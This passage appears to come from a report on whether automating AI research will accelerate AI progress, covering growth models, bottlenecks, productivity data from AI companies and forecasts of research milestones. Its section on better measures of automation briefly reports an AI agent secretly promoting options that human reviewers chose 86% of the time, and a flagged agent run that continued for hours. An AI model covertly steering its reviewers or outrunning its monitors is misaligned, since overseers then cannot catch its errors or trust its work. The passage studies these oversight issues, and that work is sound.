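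*Ȧ* = constant × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

If *λ* is larger than *β*, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the first takes a year, the first ten take just under six years, and the eleventh takes three months. With the values swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the eleventh takes four years.

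In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. Economists call this a singularity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. He shows that such growth requires the time for one trip around the loop, the generation time, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so by the eleventh doubling in the example, training would take as long as the doubling itself. Progress could still speed up after that if each generation brought a larger improvement, but with a fixed generation time it would never reach a singularity. The equation also includes only the number of AI researchers a company can run, but they may become more intelligent too, which would make progress faster.

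The ratio *λ*/*β*, known as the returns to research, has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If the returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Cunningham and colleagues use a ratio of 1 in a rough calculation, which means that progress neither speeds up nor slows down. They chose it because algorithms have become about three times as efficient per year while the people and chips devoted to research have also grown about threefold. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that fully automating AI research would lead to an explosion.

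#### What the remaining human tasks do to the loop

The first formula shows how human tasks weaken the feedback. If AI does all the research, doubling AI's speed doubles the speed of research. If AI does 99% of the work at 100 times human speed, doubling its speed raises the overall speed-up only from 50 times to 67 times. If it does 90%, the speed-up rises only from 9.2 times to 9.6 times. With returns to research of 1.5, progress accelerates only if a 1% increase in AI's speed increases research effort by more than 0.67%. In the 99% case, research effort increases by 0.5%, so progress slows down even though people do only 1% of the original work.

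However, better AI can usually do more tasks as well as do the old ones faster. Suppose that each time AI's speed doubles, the share of work left to people halves. Going from 99% automation at 100 times human speed to 99.5% at 200 times then doubles the speed-up from 50 to 100, just as doubling AI's speed would if AI did all the work. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use a more general model and also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This is good evidence that research can speed up enormously long before machines do everything, but we can't learn from a simulation whether the last research tasks will be automated quickly.

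Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close today's AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues without growth in the number of people or chips. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On their assumptions, each additional point has to make research 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI quadrupled productivity over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, then each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%, which is less than the required 15%. The true gain is probably even smaller, because the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate.

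The threshold is very uncertain, so this is less reassuring than it looks. Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve range from less than threefold to tenfold per year. If the tenfold estimate is right and research inputs still grow threefold, the returns to research are 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. If progress is 2.5-fold per year, the threshold rises to about 18%. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising, because an AI that can do most of a research project helps researchers far more than one that can only complete a line of code.

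#### Money, chips and everyone else's tasks

Companies that sell better AI earn more and can buy more chips, which gives them still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of such feedback loops add up, and that progress accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. For example, the research loop might have a strength of 0.6, the loop through chips and data for training 0.3, and the loop through chips for research 0.2. Progress would then accelerate because the strengths add up to 1.1, although none of the loops could sustain the acceleration alone.

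Because of the chip loops, research speed also depends on tasks outside research. Customers pay for AI because it does some of their work, and people have to build the data centres and chip factories. Preferences matter here too. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, even though the opponents were not objecting to the research that would have taken place in them.

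The wider loops also seem more powerful. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone can sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip designs alone and about 80% for producing more chips. These are the judgements of a few researchers who work on the subject, but the order makes sense, because doubling the number of chips doubles the compute for everything, while a better algorithm may only help if there are enough chips to test it. For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research, whereas automating research alone might not. Forecasting economic growth therefore requires knowing about far more tasks than forecasting the speed of AI research does.

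AI research could also speed up without much changing elsewhere. The research loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, not the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI that is very good at making other AI systems more efficient might still be a poor nurse or negotiator because there is too little data to learn those jobs from. This is a problem for the claim that automated researchers would soon solve "all the remaining bottlenecks" to automating everything. They might find a way to learn from less data, but doing research quickly doesn't guarantee that they will.

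### Work in research that only people can do

If no research task required a human, as a priest's work does, machines could do all of the research. But some research does need people, most clearly in medicine. Volunteers have to take a new drug before doctors can prescribe it, because researchers need to learn what it does to a human body, which a machine doesn't have.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. If machines did everything else instantly, development would still take six years, a speed-up of only about 1.7 times. AI could increase the number of new drugs much more than that by choosing better candidates. If half of them passed their trials instead of one in ten, the same number of volunteers would yield five times as many drugs. But each drug would still take six years, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.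 Trials could become shorter only if regulators accepted earlier signs of success, or computer simulations in place of patients.

The AI Impacts survey excludes aspects of tasks where being human is an intrinsic advantage, which arguably covers taking part in a drug trial. Machines could therefore meet the definitions of both milestones while drug research still had to wait for people to take the drugs and recover. The speed of research depends on everything that takes time, including what the survey excludes.

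An ethics board has to approve a trial before it begins, and a regulator has to approve the drug afterwards. People fill these roles so that someone can be held responsible, much as in a court. A board that meets once a month can delay a trial that an AI designed in an hour. If the board met daily, approved a series of trials at once or let an AI prepare its decisions, its members might need only minutes per trial. But if they have to check each design rather than just sign it, their work grows with the number of trials, and they become the bottleneck once AIs propose more trials than the members can read.

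AI laboratories don't usually need an ethics board's approval to test a new training method, but people may want to keep some decisions for themselves. Suppose a research director spends one day a month choosing what to work on, and the staff spend the other 19 working days doing the work. If AI does the staff's part a hundred times as fast, a month's work takes 1.19 days, so the overall speed-up is about 17 instead of 100. The director could recover most of the difference by choosing a year's projects in one day, but she would then find out what the AI had done only after it had finished all of them.

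Some people want such delays for the sake of safety. Ord lists restrictions that governments or companies could impose on AI that improves itself, including meaningful human control and a limit on monthly increases in AI capabilities. Such a limit would cap the pace of AI progress, no matter how many research tasks machines could do. Even without one, regulation or slow adoption could keep people doing research that machines could do, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

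Requirements to keep humans in charge of research decisions are less likely to last than the demand for human priests, because a laboratory that drops its human decision-makers gets results sooner and can overtake those that keep them. Human control over research will probably last only where a law or agreement binds all competitors, or where the people in charge believe it improves the results.

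Pure science is a partial exception, because some of its value lies in people understanding it. Many mathematicians would find little satisfaction in a correct proof that no human can follow, and some do mathematics for the challenge. They may keep working even when machines are better at it. But this doesn't slow the machines, which can build on a proof whether or not people understand or enjoy it.

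### AI research and laboratory science

AI research has unusually few of these obstacles. Chan and colleagues expect that AI companies may automate it before most other work, because it is done mainly on computers, often has clear measures of success, and is a field in which the companies have expertise and a strong reason to get ahead. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result is better. Advances in biology may depend on slower, more expensive experiments with less clear results.

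Suppose an AI project and a biology project each take 100 days. The AI project involves 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for computers. The biology project involves 40 days of thinking and analysis and 60 days of waiting for cells to grow. If AI does the thinking, programming and analysis a hundred times as fast, the AI project speeds up by a factor of 9.2 and the biology project by a factor of 1.7. Most of the 60 days of cell growth may involve hardly any human labour, so even a machine that could do every laboratory task, including pipetting, wouldn't shorten them much.

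Robots could look after a thousand cell cultures at once. That helps a lot when researchers are screening a thousand substances for one that works, but less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. AI could also reduce the number of experiments by predicting which ones will fail. But the waiting time for any single experiment would barely change. A mouse pregnancy, for example, would still last about three weeks. In AI research, progress can shorten the wait, because a more efficient training method allows a company to reach the same level of capability with a shorter training run.

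However, some AI research takes longer to test than the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. If a model needs two processes that each use half of its compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, total compute falls by only about half, for the same reason that speeding up half of a project can at most double its speed. Improvements may also run out, because a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

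Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises algorithms to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. Quick gains from such a robot are weak evidence of how well it will pick the higher apples. It would be a mistake to extrapolate from the tasks that AI has sped up so far to AI research as a whole, and a larger one to extrapolate to science in general. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, accept that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress very much, because running experiments, setting up supply chains for special materials and complying with regulation take time.

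The difference between digital and physical work can also make progress uneven within a single field. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer every dose of a vaccine.

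## What partly automated research and software work shows

Software development and AI research are the first fields in which machines do most of one kind of task, writing code, while people still do much of the rest. By November 2026, AI companies and outside researchers had measured the effects at scales ranging from a line of code to the yearly progress of a company's models. The gains tend to be smaller at larger scales.

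### Lines of code and pull requests

Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By November it wrote more than 90%, according to a company statement cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). These shares don't measure speed. If checking Claude's code took engineers as long as writing their own, the company wouldn't produce software any faster.

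Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

There is another reason to doubt that engineers finish eight times as much work. Kwa, a METR researcher who has estimated for himself what the eightfold figure implies, points out that work other than coding can limit how much code people produce. If every finished piece of work needs a fixed amount of code, planning and testing, instant coding could raise output eightfold only if engineers had spent at least seven eighths of their time coding.

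More likely, they now write more code for each thing they finish, or do work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone for four years to make them, so Claude didn't save four years of work.

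He and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers outside the AI companies and found that they made 2.09 times as many pull requests as at baseline. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to add to a program. It is closer to a finished piece of work than a line of code is, but it may correct a typo or add a major feature. Developers can also raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller requests.

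### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI estimates how long its researchers' tasks would take a person and how often AI agents complete them without help. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work, and was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

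Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase in these rates may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate to agents. The rates overstate the agents' improvement if researchers have learned which tasks agents are good at, and understate it if researchers now delegate more ambitious tasks.

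In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a step towards the automated researcher it wants by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since human interns need help too, but it means the system takes up some of its supervisor's time. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome, which may include many of the harder ones.

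Anthropic rates how independently Claude works on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, "AI collaborates", Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the parts together. At AL4, "AI leads", it does most of the task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work that month was at AL3 or above and none was fully autonomous, so about two thirds was at AL3.

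Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the line between directing an AI closely and supervising it is not sharp. The share can also grow without saving anyone time. Suppose a team does 100 hours of work a week, none of it led by AI, and then adds 35 hours of AI-led work that it would otherwise have skipped. AI now leads 26% of the team's work, but people do as much work as before.

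### Research projects and ideas

AI does best on research tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

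A score also helped Claude with a larger project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from the weak model's performance alone to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

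In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may prefer their own approaches. Still, the rejections show that an agent can do every engineering task in a project without producing research that experts accept.

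OpenAI asked its researchers who had the main ideas behind its recent models. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who work on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who work on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. People are not the most reliable judges of their own contributions, but these accounts fit the other evidence that agents do more of the execution than of the thinking.

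### Releases and the pace of progress

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared software developers' activity with what they released. AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. The 30% rise in releases is about what one would expect if coding were 36% of the work. If that part goes 2.8 times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole goes 1.3 times as fast. This calculation treats more coding activity as faster coding, which is only roughly right.

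AI companies don't have a simple equivalent of a release, so they measure their models on many benchmarks. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% faster, although its agents worked 11 times as much per researcher in October 2026 as in May.

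The acceleration at Anthropic is larger. METR found that the company made about two years' progress in one, based partly on benchmark scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Given other evidence, METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

| | Activity | Increase | Result | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
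| Software developers | Coding activity | up to 2.8 times | Releases | 1.3 times |
| OpenAI | Agents' working time per researcher | 11 times | Yearly benchmark progress | 1.2 times |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer | 8 times | Yearly benchmark progress | 1.9 times |

In all three cases, activity rose far more than results, but the two columns don't always cover the same period. OpenAI's rate of progress goes back to August 2025, when its agents did much less work than they do now, so it is weak evidence of what eleven times as much agent time achieves.

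METR's estimate has weaknesses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the period it used as a baseline. If the normal pace was 20% higher, the factor of 1.9 drops to about 1.6. The estimate also includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 without the newest of these. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise steady trend. The evidence that Anthropic redacted may not settle the matter, since much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

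#### Why twelvefold productivity might only double progress

The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey, including its small sample and the framing of its questions.

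But a large gain for researchers is compatible with a much smaller one for progress, which also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, puts numbers on this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because it isn't certain how much of the acceleration comes from AI.
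2. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

The result is close to the employees' estimate but only weakly confirms it, because Cotra's second step depends on a guess about how well labour can replace experiments. With the lower elasticity considered in the previous section, extra labour could never more than double the rate at which algorithms improve. If METR is right about the acceleration, and AI research labour caused it, the shortage of computing power for experiments probably isn't that severe yet.

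OpenAI's researchers seem to value their agents much less. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. That implies six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, not 12 times. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to give up their colleagues, but it made respondents compare the agents with something whose value they know.

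#### Anthropic's changing assessment

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of normal progress in one year, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. In August, the company reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2, although METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted figures. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

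On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had said in a safety document that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic hasn't published enough evidence for outsiders to check the claim.

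### Review, judgement and computing power

Much of the work that agents leave to people is checking. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company now has another AI system read every change first. It estimates that this system would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. That is an improvement, since human reviewers had let all of those bugs through, but the system would still have missed about two thirds of them.

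Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude spends about 80% of its session time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, the same sessions would take about a fifth of the time. However, the waiting delays research little if the person is busy with another agent, and more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once at peak times. The researcher's attention is then the limit, and a fifth or sixth agent adds little if nobody has time to read its results.

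Agents also have weaker judgement about what is worth doing. OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that people have to check closely before using it at a larger scale. Very little of what agents wrote at OpenAI in August was high-level planning. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI at the company cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

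Anthropic has tried to measure judgement by collecting 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude made a bad choice, and asking various models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which knew how each session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choices. It preferred the answer of the best model in November 2025 51% of the time, and by April 2026 this had risen to 64%. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

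Anthropic argues that AI could greatly accelerate research even if it never developed good taste, because great ideas are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This may be true, but someone still has to decide which results to trust. If agents run ten times as many experiments and people can interpret only twice as many, most of the additional experiments are wasted.

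It is harder to assess how much computing power limits research. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had much more compute than the year before, so its agents don't fully explain the record. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

People can also slow research down on purpose. In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the number of chips used for one kind of training on models of this class fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction therefore did little to reduce total computing use, though it may have pushed researchers towards less valuable projects.

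### Whether the gap between activity and results will close

One optimistic explanation is that results take time. Researchers have to turn an idea into code, test it at increasing scale and include it in a large training run before it can affect a benchmark score. Most of the growth in OpenAI's use of agents happened after May 2026, so many of the resulting improvements may not have reached a finished model yet. Developers outside the AI companies may also be working on larger programs they haven't released.

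If this is right, progress should speed up over the next year or so even if agents get no better. If review and judgement are the limit, activity will keep growing much faster than results until machines can do more of the checking and choosing. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident and changed its mind about this several times during the assessment. An OpenAI researcher said he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in choosing ideas for long.

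The measures may also miss changes in quality. A 30% increase in releases could understate the gain if each release now does more or has fewer faults. The downloads offer little support for this, but they are a poor test, because AI doesn't give users more time to try new software. Quality can also fall as quantity rises. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, so some of the growth in code came while the code was getting worse on average.

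Delay and quality probably explain some of the gap between activity and results, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. People at both companies describe review and judgement as obstacles in their daily work, and the gap appears among ordinary software developers as well as in AI research. Current evidence suggests that automating most of the coding has made research faster, perhaps twice as fast at one company, but by much less than the growth in code.

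### Better measures of automation

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests how well AI companies monitor their agents, argue that the usual measures of automation will soon be useless. Once AI writes 95% of a company's code, that share has almost no room to rise, and the amount of code or number of agent hours can grow without any progress. They suggest reporting automation levels separately for each type of task, and flagging any line of research in which AI leads every task.

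This would resolve an ambiguity in Anthropic's 26%. Claude might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, in which case people can still delay every project. The average would be the same if Claude led every task in a quarter of the projects, but those projects could then run at machine speed. Another proposal is to report how much compute agents can use for experiments without asking anyone, since an agent that is allowed to choose its own experiments can make little progress without chips to run them on.

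Some of the proposals concern human review. Companies could plant errors in agents' work and count how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. They could also report how long people take to act on a warning. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it 3 minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

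Pistillo and colleagues want these figures mainly for safety, but they would also show how much human review slows research. In one trial, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. A reviewer who approves nearly everything barely slows research but catches few mistakes. If a company's research sped up while its reviewers missed more of the planted errors, some of the extra speed would come from less careful checking.

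## Milestones defined on research itself

Forecasting when AI will speed up research requires choosing an event to date. The AI Impacts survey includes three: machines being able to do every task, every occupation, and the job of an AI researcher. Work unrelated to research, such as fitting a bathroom, could delay the first two. The third covers only AI research, and respondents to the 2023 survey put it after 2050. Other forecasters have defined milestones for research itself, and many of them expect these much sooner.

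### Research before unemployment

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, coined the term PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He argues in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI* that PASTA could come soon after mass unemployment from AI, or even before it. Many people instead think of mass unemployment as a near-term problem and of AI that transforms science as a distant one.

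He gives the example of the more than three million truck drivers in the United States. If machines replaced them, the drivers would find other work, as people have through centuries of automation. They would become permanently unemployable only if machines outperformed them at essentially everything anyone would pay them to do. That includes caring for people who want human company, doing intricate manual work, interviewing neighbours, producing training data for tasks AI does poorly, and perhaps working on small, picturesque farms. These jobs might even pay well, because automation elsewhere would make customers richer. Making even the least skilled tenth of workers unemployable could therefore require AI with human-level language, logic, motor control and social skills.

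An AI with all those abilities might be close to doing everything that successful scientists and engineers do. PASTA may not need all of them, since research doesn't require some kinds of motor control and social interaction. Karnofsky suspects that people who expect machines to replace low-skilled workers decades before they replace scientists are assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for machines.

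The argument is convincing about permanent unemployment, but Karnofsky sets aside temporary job losses, which could be severe much earlier. PASTA also covers all of science, much of which needs skilled manual work in a laboratory, so the claim is easier to accept for AI research than for biology. The argument is still a good reason not to use unemployment as an early warning of automated research, because unemployment could stay normal until machines were doing most of the research.

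### Coders, researchers and experts

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path from today's AI into stages, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows three stages before superintelligence. The forecasts for the first come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the forecasts for the other two come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

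| Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Medians in August 2026: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | November 2026: likely during 2027, according to all the authors |
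| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | November 2026: 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down.

The first two conditions are weaker than they sound because they compare AI without people to people without AI, while a real company can have both. Kokotajlo estimates that when the automated coder arrives, AI will make engineers about 20 times as fast as they would be without it. At that point, the company would be equally willing to lose its engineers or its AI. If it cares only about coding output, AI alone must therefore produce as much as the engineers alone, which is about a twentieth of what they produce together. A company that fired its engineers that day would lose about 95% of its coding output, so the tasks left to people can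 still limit the pace when the milestone arrives.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029 until AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. A simple model in the August update shows how much such dates depend on the inputs. It assumes that the extra speed AI gives engineers, the speed-up minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and a speed-up of 20 at the automated coder milestone. The extra speed therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

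In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at 4. If the same calculation starts from that figure instead, it gives September 2027. If it starts from 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers something like a lower bound, it gives spring 2030. Disagreement about how useful AI is today can therefore move the date by more than two and a half years.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the full model and warns that a single one could move the automated coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. METR's alternative has eight parameters and uses a different milestone, the automation of a given share of research work. If AI did 99% of that work a hundred times as fast as people, the remaining 1% could still take up half the time.

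#### The November update

METR's report on Anthropic changed the AI Futures forecasts within days. If progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

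Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extrapolating AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the automation levels that Anthropic reports gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date if the simulations must also match only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

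Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so they are not independent. The group also couldn't establish why its earlier model had been so far off. That model gave a 4% chance to what then happened, which may have been bad luck, but more likely something in the model was wrong and still is. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He would still be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

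#### Company targets and complete handoff

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a little later than the AI Futures forecast for its superhuman researcher and decades before the survey's date for the occupation. Outsiders can see from the target what OpenAI is working towards, but the company will also judge whether it has succeeded. A system that meets the target could, like the research intern OpenAI announced in September, need more help than the word "automated" suggests.

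Pistillo and colleagues define a stricter milestone, complete "handoff". In a handoff, AI agents do the research, other agents review their work, and agents make the decisions, from choosing research questions to approving expensive training runs. Handoff is complete when AI develops its successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies expect this to happen between 2027 and 2028.

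Complete handoff requires AI to have the authority to act as well as the ability, so it depends partly on adoption. A company could automate everything else and keep a committee that approves each large training run. If the committee met for one day every three months, research would lose very little time, yet the handoff would never be complete. Some human review already takes little time. People read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work that Anthropic's monitors flag each week. How long people take therefore matters more for predicting speed than whether any are left, although the presence of people with the power to stop a project matters much more for safety than for speed.

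### Speed as the milestone

A forecaster could also predict when research will accelerate, instead of what machines will be able to do. Anthropic's safety policy uses such a milestone, set at two years' progress in one year. Nothing irrelevant to research can delay this kind of milestone, but it is hard to tell when a company has reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic already has, according to a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, describes other researchers' doubts. Some point to how much Anthropic redacted. Others point to its spending on computing power, which seems to have grown even faster than its models' capabilities, although METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

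A milestone defined on speed also gives no warning, because people recognise it only after research has accelerated. Predicting it requires knowing which abilities usually precede it. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute studied this by asking 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to run at three times its earlier pace for two years before 2029. The participants answered first without any condition and then assuming various advances in AI research.

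Without any condition, the median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5%. Assuming that AI outperformed people on day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, because many participants already expected this to happen by 2027.

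The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI can replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts treated this condition as much stronger evidence of an acceleration than AI that could do a month-long project. With eight people, one or two unusual answers can shift the median, and METR warns that its experts are not representative. A panel would also probably agree that AI can replace researchers only after seeing a lot of other evidence of fast progress.

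The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the probability of events such as energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. Without assuming an acceleration, the experts' medians were above 18% for each event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. The experts generally took an acceleration on this scale to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, but some superforecasters didn't.

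### The share of work that AI can do

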